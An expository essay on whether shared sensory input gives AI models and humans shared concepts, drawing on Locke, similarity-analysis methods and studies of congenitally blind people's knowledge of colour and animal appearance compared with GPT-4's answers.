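# Does shared sensory input lead to shared concepts between AI and humans?

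## What sharing a concept means and how it is measured

A concept is whatever a person or an AI model uses to sort things into kinds, judge how alike they are and infer their properties. Someone with the concept of a swan can tell swans from geese, finds a swan more like a duck than like a lorry, and expects an unfamiliar swan to lay eggs. Early large language models learned any concepts they have from text alone. Many newer ones also learn from images, and some from sound and video, which is called multimodal training. Some people expect this to give the models human concepts, since they would be learning about the world through something like human senses.

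It is reasonable to expect shared sensory input to lead to shared concepts. People learn the word "red" while looking at red things. A text-only model, which learns without images, sound or video, has only the words that appear around "red". For such a model, as Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) complain in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, red is "somewhere between apple, communist, sunrise, and wine". Pictures seem likely to supply what is missing, and some experiments support this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision models with people on an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. Models trained on images together with text matched the human choices substantially better than models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Seeing What Tastes Good*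 (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could identify the attributes of objects from a model's internal numbers. Image models trained with text did better than models trained only on images or only on text.

Both results, though, compare models that all process images, and the better ones differ in their use of text. The results may therefore show how text helps vision rather than how vision helps language. In the odd-one-out study, larger and more varied sets of labelled images also helped, so some of the gain may come from the breadth of the data. People who have never been able to see are also a difficult case for the idea that shared concepts come from shared sensory input. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, their knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even about things most people learn by looking.

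### Four things "shared" can mean

At a minimum, two people share a concept if they use it to pick out the same things, such as when they agree on which birds are swans and which are geese. Language makes a weak form of this agreement easy to reach. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people can talk about elms without being able to tell them from beeches, because they can leave the difference to experts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A test that only checks whether someone uses the word "elm" properly may therefore not reveal that they can't tell the trees apart.

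Sharing a concept can also mean judging the same things to be similar. Two people can agree on which animals are swans, yet one finds a swan more like a crow and the other finds it more like a polar bear. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that human similarity judgements depend on context and are not symmetrical: people may rate A's similarity to B differently from B's similarity to A. Later work by Robert Nosofsky recovered a good fit to human judgements by letting the weight of each dimension, such as colour or size, vary with context. Two people could therefore use all the same dimensions and still disagree because they weight them differently.

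People can also share a concept by drawing the same inferences with it. One test is to tell two people that swans can carry some disease and see whether both infer that ducks might carry it too. Drawing the same inferences differs from picking out the same things, and one can occur without the other. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, distinguishes referential from inferential competence with words and cites evidence that brain damage can impair one but not the other.

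Finally, "shared" can mean having the same experience. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box only they can look into, and that everyone calls the contents a beetle. The word works in conversation whether or not the boxes hold the same thing. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* discusses a related thought experiment by Frank Jackson, in which Mary studies colour from inside a black-and-white room. The question is whether she would learn anything from seeing red for the first time.

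The evidence on people and models concerns how they pick things out, compare them and draw inferences about them. It doesn't show whether their experiences are alike, because two systems could do all of this identically while their experiences differed, or while one of them had none. Some philosophers also leave experience out of their account of concepts. On the abilities view, as Margolis and Laurence (2023) explain in *Concepts*, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Most cognitive scientists would rather say that concepts are the mental representations behind those abilities, but the tests are the same on either view.

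### Locke on colour

The classic argument that some concepts require a particular sense comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke distinguishes complex ideas, which have parts, from simple ones, such as red or the taste of pineapple, which have none. A definition explains one word by several others that stand for different ideas, so it works only if the idea being defined has parts for those words to name. Red has no parts, so no definition can convey it, and the only way to teach someone what red is is to show them something red. Locke tells of a blind man who tried to understand colour words with the help of books and friends, and one day boasted that he understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet.

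Locke's claim is narrower than the anecdote suggests. He thinks words can explain a statue to a blind man, who has already learned the idea of shape by touch, but cannot explain a painting to him. Words can also explain a rainbow to someone who has never seen one but knows the colours. His theory therefore predicts that people born blind will have no special trouble understanding shape but will fail to understand colour.

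Whether they fail depends on what counts as understanding. If it means having the sensation, no test of sorting or reasoning could prove Locke wrong, but his claim looks weak if it means being able to compare colours and reason about them. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that blind people can make causal inferences about colours. Locke partly concedes the point when he allows that someone told which familiar tastes a pineapple resembles gets some way towards its flavour. The trumpet was also a more reasonable answer than it seems. Scarlet and the trumpet are by far the most common pairing of a colour with an instrument's sound, according to Spence and Di Stefano (2026) in *Aligning sensations*, who suggest that the two may go together because both are arousing. Some later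 writers may have taken the idea from Locke, though.

### Do concepts consist of sensory traces?

The modern version of the dispute is about what concepts are made of. David Hume held that people form them from copies of sensations. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has revived this view. He holds that every human concept is a copy of perceptual representations or a combination of such copies. In the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's related theory, thinking of a hammer is partly re-enacting the experience of seeing and gripping one. Rival theories treat concepts as amodal, meaning that they are not tied to any of the senses. In these theories, concepts work like words in an inner language, and the symbol for a lamp need not resemble a lamp any more than the word "lamp" does.

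Defenders of sensory traces ask how amodal symbols could mean anything if each connects only to other symbols. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Defenders also cite brain imaging showing that understanding "kick" engages areas similar to those that control kicking. Opponents point to concepts with no obvious look or feel, such as truth, entropy and nineteen. Friedrich and colleagues answer that emotions and inner states, such as the feeling of recognising that something is true, can ground abstract concepts too. The imaging evidence is weaker than it first appears because, as Margolis and Laurence note, people might use imagery to solve a task and still have amodal concepts. The most widely accepted view is now a hybrid, in which concepts draw on both formats depending on the task.

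Evidence from people born blind challenges both camps but doesn't decide between them. If their concept of a swan exactly matched a sighted person's, that would count against any theory that treats visual traces as essential to the concept. A defender of sensory traces could still say that touch and hearing had supplied the traces instead.

### How the two kinds of model learn

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a text-only model consists mostly of having it repeatedly predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjusting its internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. The model isn't separately taught what words mean. It learns to produce a list of numbers, called a representation, for each word in its context, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists.

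A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Most of these models convert the image into tokens, which a language model processes along with the words. The model is usually still trained to predict text, but it can now use the image to do so. CLIP, an older and simpler design, has an image encoder and a text encoder that are trained together so that an image and its caption receive similar lists of numbers.

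*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) classes GPT-3.5 and PaLM as text-only models and GPT-4 and Gemini as text-and-image models. However, comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is a poor test of the effect of vision because the two differ in many other ways. It is better to compare a text-only model with a vision-language model built on it or on the same model family.

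How much vision can help a model depends on how much language already conveys about sensory experience. Xie and Alanwar argue that text contains words and the relations among them, so a text-only model can recover which things are alike but must guess what they look like. Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that text alone can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, but maintains that the question is still open. Some researchers go further and expect all large models to converge on similar representations, whatever their input.

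### Comparing two sets of similarity judgements

Suppose two people each sort a polar bear, a swan, a crow and a panther into two groups of two. One sorts by colour and the other by kind of animal. The four animals make six possible pairs, and for each person, a pair scores 1 if that person grouped the two animals together and 0 if not.

| Pair | Sorting by colour | Sorting by kind |
|---|---|---|
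| Polar bear, swan | 1 | 0 |
| Crow, panther | 1 | 0 |
| Swan, crow | 0 | 1 |
| Polar bear, panther | 0 | 1 |
| Polar bear, crow | 0 | 0 |
| Swan, panther | 0 | 0 |

Each column lists the entries of a small similarity matrix, a table of how alike each pair of items is. The correlation between the columns measures how far the two people agree. Each column has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. No pair scores 1 in both columns, so the covariance is 0 − 1/9, and dividing it by the variance gives a correlation of −0.5. The correlation stays above −1 because both people separate the polar bear from the crow and the swan from the panther. There are only three ways to split four animals into two pairs. Any two different ways correlate at −0.5 and identical ones correlate at 1, so random sorting would give an average correlation of zero.

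Real studies use more items and finer scores. People rate pairs on a scale, arrange pictures so that similar ones are close together, or pick the odd one out. Researchers can ask a model the same questions or compute the distance between its representations of each pair. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the rank order of the entries, because a model's distances may not rise in proportion to those from a brain. The method is very convenient because researchers don't have to match a neuron, or a person's rating, with a particular number inside a model.

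However, two matrices can match even when they are based on different features. Someone who sorted the four animals by whether they live around water would also put the polar bear with the swan and the crow with the panther. Their matrix would correlate perfectly with the colour-sorter's, though the two would draw different inferences. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, acknowledge that such comparisons leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world. Property generation, in which a person or model lists whatever comes to mind for a word, helps to show which features they are using.

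### The human ceiling

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so a model should be compared with the human ceiling rather than with a perfect correlation. The human ceiling is how well one group of people predicts another on the same task. Nili and colleagues place a ceiling of this kind between a low and a high estimate. The low estimate correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, and the high estimate includes the person's own matrix in the average.

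If five people in a group of ten sort the animals by colour and the other five sort them by kind, the low estimate of the ceiling is about 0.33 and the high estimate is 0.5. A model that sorts purely by colour agrees perfectly with half the group and scores −0.5 with the rest, for an average of 0.25. That is far below a perfect score of 1 but fairly close to the low estimate. A model that reproduced the group average exactly would score 0.5, the best possible, even though nobody in the group sorts the animals that way. A model can therefore reach the ceiling, predicting people as well as the data allow, without having any individual's concepts.

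A low ceiling can come from careless answers or too little data, but also from real differences between people. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used similarity ratings and judgements about features to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings. People tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared the meanings they held. A model with "human concepts" would therefore have to match either a particular person's concepts or the variation across people.

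### What the human cases can separate

People usually experience the senses, language and culture together, so it is hard to say which of them gives people their concepts. Studying four groups of people can partly separate these influences. Congenitally blind people lack sight but grow up with the language and culture of the sighted people around them. People with red-green colour blindness have altered colour vision. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that the condition affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European origin. They have never seen certain colours as others do, but they know the same traffic lights and idioms. People who gain sight late already have a stock of concepts, which lets researchers approach William Molyneux's old question of whether such a person could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. Speakers of different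 languages have much the same senses but differ in language and often in culture.

If blind and sighted people agree about something, then sight is not necessary for knowing it, whereas disagreement between sighted speakers of two languages would show that having the same senses is not sufficient for having the same concepts. People who hope that multimodal training will produce human concepts are mainly assuming that shared sensory input is sufficient, so the comparison across languages matters at least as much as the better-known comparison between blind and sighted people.

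People born blind learn about the world from more than language. They have touch, hearing, a body that gets hungry and cold, and other people to talk to about things they can both handle. Locke's blind man, for example, could feel the statue's face. Xie and Alanwar draw a parallel between text-only models and blind people, noting that blind people's knowledge of how animals look is weakest on colour. But a text-only model's training includes nothing like these other sources, so blind people's success does not show that language alone is enough.

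People also learn from far less language than models do. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude below what a large language model trains on. As Pavlick observes, children do not learn by reading the internet repeatedly and predicting each word. If a model gets colours right from text alone, then a large enough collection of text contains the information, but this does not establish whether a blind person could learn it from a lifetime of conversation.

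## What people born blind know about how things look

Locke expected people born blind to understand shapes but not colours. In the 1930s, some educational psychologists called blind people's use of words for colour and light "verbalisms", because they thought the words were meaningless to anyone who had never seen. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this view with a close study of Kelli, a girl born blind. Kelli began to understand and use "look", "see" and colour words at about the same age as sighted children. At four she knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes, that physical things have colours but ideas don't, and that someone can look without seeing. She also knew the colours of a few familiar things, including her golden dog.

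Other blind children are slower to start talking. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared parents' reports of the words that 40 congenitally blind children could say with similar reports for 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average. But a late start doesn't mean that they never learn what the words mean, and studies of adults better show how much blind people eventually learn.

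### Sorting animals into piles

Animals make a good test because their size, shape, skin and colour are fairly constant within a species, and because blind people rarely get to touch animals such as rhinoceroses. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 congenitally blind adults at a National Federation of the Blind convention and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people took part online, and their answers were the standard for the size and height questions and for one of the two shape tasks.

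Participants ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They sorted 30 cards, each with an animal's name in Braille or print, into as many piles as they liked, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For shape, they also did an odd-one-out task with spoken names. Finally, they said whether each of another 30 animals had scales, feathers, skin or fur.

The researchers turned each person's piles into a similarity matrix, as in the earlier example of the polar bear and the swan. They then averaged the matrices within each group and correlated the two averages. They also correlated each person's matrix with the group averages, leaving that person out of their own group's average.

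| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted person with other sighted people | Blind person with sighted group | Blind person with other blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The correlations between groups are mostly higher than those for individuals because averaging cancels out personal quirks. Sighted people's agreement with each other gives the low estimate of the human ceiling. For shape, blind participants came close enough to this estimate that the gap could be due to chance. They fell clearly short for texture and very far short for colour, where no blind participant sorted like the sighted group. Blind people also barely agreed with each other about colour, so they don't seem to share an alternative scheme of animal colours. Sighted participants put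 the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile and the pig and flamingo in a pink one, but no such piles emerged from the blind participants' sortings.

In the ordering tasks, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but individuals' rankings differed considerably more. Sighted participants gave 81% of the animals the same size rank as the online group did, compared with 50% for blind participants. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. The results for shape were similar. Blind participants tended to group all the land mammals together, while sighted participants separated the gorilla, the bears and the sloth from animals such as deer and lions.

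### Description or inference?

Blind people can't have learned most of this by touch, so much of it presumably came through language. Most obviously, they could remember sighted people's descriptions of how things look. If so, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

To measure how easily colour, texture and shape can be described, Kim and colleagues asked participants to label their piles. For each animal, they calculated the chance that two words drawn at random from all the labels sighted people gave its piles would match. If each different word appears *n* times among *N* words, the chance is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the different words, divided by *N*(*N* − 1). For example, if eight out of ten words for the swan's pile were "white" and the other two were "pale", the score would be (56 + 2)/90, or about 0.64. The actual scores averaged 0.47 for colour,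 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Almost everyone used the same one or two words for a colour, but labels for shapes were long and varied, and often mentioned features, such as having four legs, that applied to several piles.

Colour was therefore the easiest feature to put into words, but blind and sighted people disagreed about it most, while shape was the hardest to put into words and they agreed about it most. If blind people learned what animals look like from descriptions, we would expect the opposite. The researchers concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but knowing that swans and crows are birds isn't enough to infer that swans are white and crows are black.

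The mistakes fit this explanation well. When asked which animal's shape was the odd one out among a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind participants, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which most land mammals have. Inference worked better than sight for sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. Blind participants were more likely to say correctly that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Even when blind participants sorted the animals by colour, their piles followed evolutionary relationships to some extent, with a correlation of 0.21, compared with close to zero for sighted participants.

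Locke would say this is because blind people have felt shapes but have never experienced colours. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. But the blind participants knew what fur feels like and still attributed it to hippos, so experiencing a property isn't enough to know which animals have it. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with appearance. Blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, and even on what the animals eat, they agreed with sighted participants less than sighted participants agreed with each other.

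A more damaging objection is that, although colours may be easy to describe, people don't often describe them correctly in conversation, since hardly anyone bothers to mention that an elephant is grey. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, counted which colour words went with the names of the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. "White elephant", for instance, was more common than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions of an animal's colour were of its typical colour. A blind person who learned from such descriptions would end up confused about colour, which is what the sorting task found. They also argued that the inference theory is circular, because people first have to learn what kind of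 animal something is, probably by hearing about it.

In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that blind people don't learn by counting which words occur together. Counts of colour words near animal names included the Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and the pink milk that hippos supposedly produce. When blind participants sorted animals into piles by colour and labelled the piles, they gave animals their typical colour more often than the most common wrong one, so the counts didn't match what they knew. Listeners understand that "this crow is white" describes an exception and that "crows are black" describes crows in general.

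The reply works against word-counting, but people who interpret descriptions intelligently are still learning from descriptions. The original argument also assumed that colours are common in speech as well as easy to name, and the subtitles cast doubt on that. Mistakes are better evidence for inference, because someone who thinks hippos are furry probably didn't hear it from anyone. The circularity objection still has some force. People born blind may learn the kinds of animal and a few striking facts from what others say, then use these to infer the rest.

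Word statistics can also capture kinds, such as birds, which makes learning from them harder to distinguish from reasoning about kinds. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis by Molly Lewis and others using a model that represents each word by the words that appear near it. The model's similarities predicted both blind and sighted people's judgements about animals, but they predicted colour less well than shape, and only for blind people. Such a model has no procedure for reasoning from "bird" to "feathers", but it can still reflect the results of other people's reasoning, because words for birds occur in similar contexts.

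Anceresi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which early-blind and sighted Italians heard strings of sounds and decided whether each was a real word. Both groups were faster with words that had many close neighbours in meaning, as measured by a language model trained on word patterns. The effect was larger in blind people, which suggests that they rely more on patterns in language. But the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, and recognising a word is very different from knowing what the thing it names looks like.

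### Knowing why bananas match

A person can understand a great deal about colour without knowing the colour of a flamingo. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two colleagues studied 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted participants. They separated knowing facts about particular colours from understanding why things have the colours they do.

In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), blind and sighted participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Some objects were natural (e.g. lemons), some were artefacts whose colour serves a purpose (e.g. stop signs), and others were artefacts whose colour doesn't matter much (e.g. cars). Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones.

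The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match, but that two cars probably wouldn't. Both groups also gave higher ratings to artefacts whose colour other people had judged more important to their function, with correlations of 0.55 for sighted participants and 0.60 for blind participants. A control question asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object. The pattern reversed, with participants answering that two people would use a car in the same way but might do different things with a leaf. This suggests that participants weren't just assuming that natural things are more uniform in every respect.

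Blind people might have picked up separate facts about real objects such as lemons and cars, so the second experiment used invented objects from an imaginary island, including green gems used for power and a yellow device for spraying odourless chemicals around the home. The participants learned the colour of one example and judged whether the next would match it. With real objects, blind participants had distinguished slightly less sharply between natural things and ordinary artefacts than sighted participants did, but this difference disappeared with the invented ones. Sighted people's extra confidence about real fruit may therefore have come from remembering fruit they had seen, while both groups reasoned in the same way.

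Participants also explained why objects had their colours, and coders classified the explanations without knowing which group had given them. For natural objects, about a third of each group said that was just how the thing was, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. About half of each group attributed functional colours to convention, and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. For artefacts such as books, both groups most often mentioned someone's taste.

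In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny argues that blind participants understood colour but often lacked isolated facts about it. This is the reverse of a common intuition going back to Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding. Locke's defenders could reply that much of this understanding is about kinds of object rather than colour. Someone who knows that natural kinds share their physical properties could make the same prediction about a property they had never experienced or even heard of. But this reply doesn't account for the participants who said that a colour makes a stop sign easier to see, which requires knowing what colours do for sighted people.

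### Facts that blind people know but don't use

In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar common objects are correlated at more than 0.88 overall. The two groups judged tools in much the same way, but colour influenced only the sighted participants' judgements of fruit and vegetables. It did not influence the judgements even of blind participants who correctly said that bananas are yellow.

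Both groups therefore knew the colours, but only sighted people used them to judge how similar things were. A quiz about the colours of fruit would not have revealed this difference. Sighted people use colour to find bananas and to see whether they are ripe. Blind people can't use it this way, so it may be sensible for them to give it little weight. The difference need not mean that they store colour in another format.

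Blind people may give more weight to touch than sighted people do. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly people experience each of 100 things through six senses, including sensations inside the body. On a scale from 0 to 5, blind participants rated touch 3.35 on average, and sighted participants rated it 2.74. Blind participants gave touch higher ratings for food, musical instruments, fabrics and even things known mainly for their smell. Animals were the exception, perhaps because only two of the 20 on the list were common pets.

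Blind and sighted participants' average ratings for vision did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence of shared concepts, because the question was about what "people" experience, and a blind person can know that most people recognise a peacock by sight. The two groups' ratings for individual words matched less well for vision than for any other sense, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for touch. Sighted participants rated perfume as much more visual than blind participants did. The researchers suggest this is because blind people have had little experience of the bottles.

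In a property generation task, people list the features of things without being asked about any particular sense. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth or early life, and 30 sighted ones, to list at least five features of animals, objects that people handle, such as spoons, and objects too large to handle, such as bridges. The lists overlapped a good deal. Blind participants listed fewer sensory features for animals, but not overall. They mentioned colour and size less often and animals' sounds more often. Sighted participants named specific colours, such as yellow for a lion, while blind participants tended to say only that something was colourful.

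The same people also had six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone. Blind participants produced gestures for fewer of the animals and large objects than sighted participants did, but the groups did not differ significantly for things like spoons. Blind participants traced outlines in the air about a quarter as often. For a spoon, sighted participants mimed eating, whereas blind participants were more likely than sighted ones to form its hollow with their hands. Blind participants listed the shapes of large objects more often than sighted participants did, though they traced them less often. They might know that a bridge is arched without having the continuous spatial knowledge that makes the arch easy to trace.

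However, gesture is visual, and people who have never watched anyone else gesture may be less practised at it. Blind participants also mimed using handheld objects less often. The researchers had not predicted this, and unfamiliarity with objects such as spoons can't explain it. The feature lists are therefore better evidence about concepts. They are also consistent with the participants' later comments that animals had been especially hard because they didn't know how some of them moved.

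### Sparrows, sparkles and the brain

Blind and sighted people also agreed less about animals than about some other categories when they compared them by meaning rather than appearance. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2024), Hauptman, Elli and colleagues had 21 congenitally blind and 22 sighted adults rate the similarity of pairs of words during brain scans. Both words in a pair came from the same category, such as birds, mammals, places, or verbs for light, sound, or actions of the hand or mouth. The two groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.93 for mouth verbs such as "bite" and "lick", but only 0.69 for mammals and 0.61 for birds. Blind participants also agreed less with each other about birds than sighted participants did, so their judgements may be less settled rather than systematically different.

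Verbs for light gave a very different result. In the published version of the study, Hauptman and colleagues report that blind and sighted participants made indistinguishable judgements about verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow", which describe things people can perceive only by sight. Earlier work had found that blind people distinguish these verbs by how bright the light is and whether it is steady or intermittent. They may be able to do this because sounds also vary in intensity and rhythm, so knowing how a beep differs from a hum could help a blind person understand how a flash differs from a glow.

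Blind and sighted people differed less in their brain scans than in their ratings. In both groups, part of the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, responded more to names of animals than to names of places. An area around the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, responded more to verbs than to nouns, and its patterns of activity differed between types of verb. Some researchers had attributed this area's response to verbs of motion to stored visual images. Others had suggested that blind people might use sounds there instead, such as the noise of bouncing rather than the sight of it. Verbs for light help test this suggestion because they describe silent events, and blind people's responses to them were also similar to sighted people's.

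This is evidence that the brain does not need visual experience to develop its usual organisation for such concepts. It is weaker evidence about whether the concepts have the same content. The scans compared broad categories, such as animals with places, whereas the differences in people's ratings were between one bird and another. The patterns for animals and places were also less distinct in blind participants, and the researchers had excluded one blind person whose similarity judgements were unlike the rest of the group's. Some other studies have found that colour words produce responses in the visual areas of sighted people but not of blind people. Sighted people may therefore represent colours in a visual form that blind people lack, as well as in an abstract form that both groups share.

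Blindness changes the brain's visual areas. In Hauptman and colleagues' study, these areas were active when blind participants heard words, but not when sighted participants did. Bedny and Saxe (2012), in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, point out that the visual areas of people born blind take part in processing language. Experience therefore affects the brain, so fixed wiring does not explain why blind and sighted people have similar concepts. Bedny and Saxe conclude that blindness changes sensory representations but leaves conceptual ones largely unchanged.

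People born blind largely share sighted people's way of sorting the world into kinds and reasoning about those kinds. They can know without sight that birds have feathers, that two lemons will match in colour and that sparkling differs from glowing. They tend to lack knowledge that they can't infer from other things they know. The biggest gap is in the colours of particular things, which only sight can reveal directly. Smaller gaps appear in fine distinctions, such as whether a bear is bigger than a cow, which people could in principle settle by touch but rarely do.

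## Colour questions put to blind people, colour-blind people and language models

People born blind can explain why two lemons match in colour, even if they don't know what colour lemons are. They must get much of this understanding from language, so a language model should be able to learn some of it too. Several teams have tested this by asking people and models the same colour questions. Most of the models they used are old as of late 2026. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, GPT-4 and its image-reading version GPT-4V in 2023, and GPT-4o in 2024. Their mistakes are weak evidence about newer models, though their correct answers still show what training can teach a model.

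### Guessing how many colours an object has

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects. In each pair, having many colours suited the purpose of one object but not the other. For example, the researchers paired a fairy tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

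This design helps separate reasoning about causes from recalling facts. Blind people can't remember what either book looks like, and hardly anyone mentions in conversation how many colours a manual has. Knowing that both objects are books doesn't help much either. But someone who knows that publishers want to hold children's attention can work out that the fairy tale book is probably more colourful.

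Blind and sighted participants both gave higher estimates for objects that benefit from colour, by about the same amount. Another 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with sighted participants' estimates and 0.82 with blind participants' estimates. When explaining their answers, some sighted participants mentioned books they owned, while one blind participant said of fairy tale books that "colors grab a kid's attention".

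The design doesn't rule out recall completely. People often call children's books colourful, so some blind participants may have remembered hearing this. The usefulness ratings also came from sighted people, who may have judged colour to be more useful on objects they remembered as colourful.

The researchers measured agreement with a reference group of 40 of the sighted adults. They compared estimates for all 60 objects, then the differences within pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual.

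| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Other sighted people with the sighted reference group | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The figures for all 60 objects are averages of individual people's correlations, while the figures for pairs compare whole groups. The 60-object figures slightly favour people over GPT-4, because they compare each participant with the average of 40 sighted people but with only one set of answers from GPT-4.

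GPT-4's differences within pairs matched blind people's, but did not reliably match sighted people's. Because blind people's differences did match sighted people's, Hauptman and colleagues concluded that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness from language in partly different ways. But GPT-4's correlation with sighted people, 0.23, is based on only 30 pairs. The true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.55, so GPT-4 might agree with sighted people as closely as blind people do. Some of GPT-4's guesses were strange, however. For example, it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than its average for the other objects, while sighted people gave the tape slightly fewer than their average.

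GPT-4 may also have reached similar answers by recalling descriptions from its vast training text, where blind people had to reason. Asked for the colours of animals, it answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, facts that few people would have heard in conversation. Its explanations don't reveal whether it recalled an answer or reasoned its way there. It justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", which sounds like a sighted person's memory but is probably an imitation of how people explain such answers.

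### Did GPT-4 learn from text alone?

Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as text-only and trained exclusively on text, but *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) describes GPT-4 as also trained on images. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) call GPT-4 multimodal in one part of *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* and a language-only variant in another.

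"Text-only" can describe either the input a model accepts from users or the data it was trained on. A version that accepts only text may still have been trained on images. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4's training for outsiders to isolate the effect of any images used in it.

This matters because Hauptman and colleagues included GPT-4 to find out whether language contains enough information about how colourful things are. If GPT-4 trained on pictures of fairy tale books, its success doesn't show that language is enough. This doesn't affect the findings about blind people, who had never seen the books. GPT-4's answers weakly suggest that pictures contributed little, because a model that had learned colourfulness from pictures should resemble sighted people more than blind people. But models that clearly trained only on text provide better evidence about what language can teach.

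### How text can teach that red is hot

People tend to think of red as hot and blue as cold. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) point out in *Learning about color from language* that some of these associations have an obvious visual source, such as glowing embers. Yet many people born blind have very similar associations.

A learner could pick up colour associations from which words occur together. A phrase such as "red-hot" connects red with heat directly, but the connection can also be indirect. If "yellow" and "ripe" both occur near "banana", a learner can connect yellow with ripeness even if the two words never occur together.

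For example, suppose that in some text "red" occurs three times near "embers", twice near "chilli" and once near "ice". The counts for "hot" are four, two and zero, and those for "cold" are zero, one and five. Cosine is a common measure of how similar two such lists are. It is the sum of the products of the matching counts, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. For "red" and "hot", this gives 16/√(14 × 20), or about 0.96. For "red" and "cold", it gives 7/√(14 × 26), or about 0.37. By this measure, "red" is much more similar to "hot" than to "cold", although the calculation doesn't use how often "red" occurs near either word.

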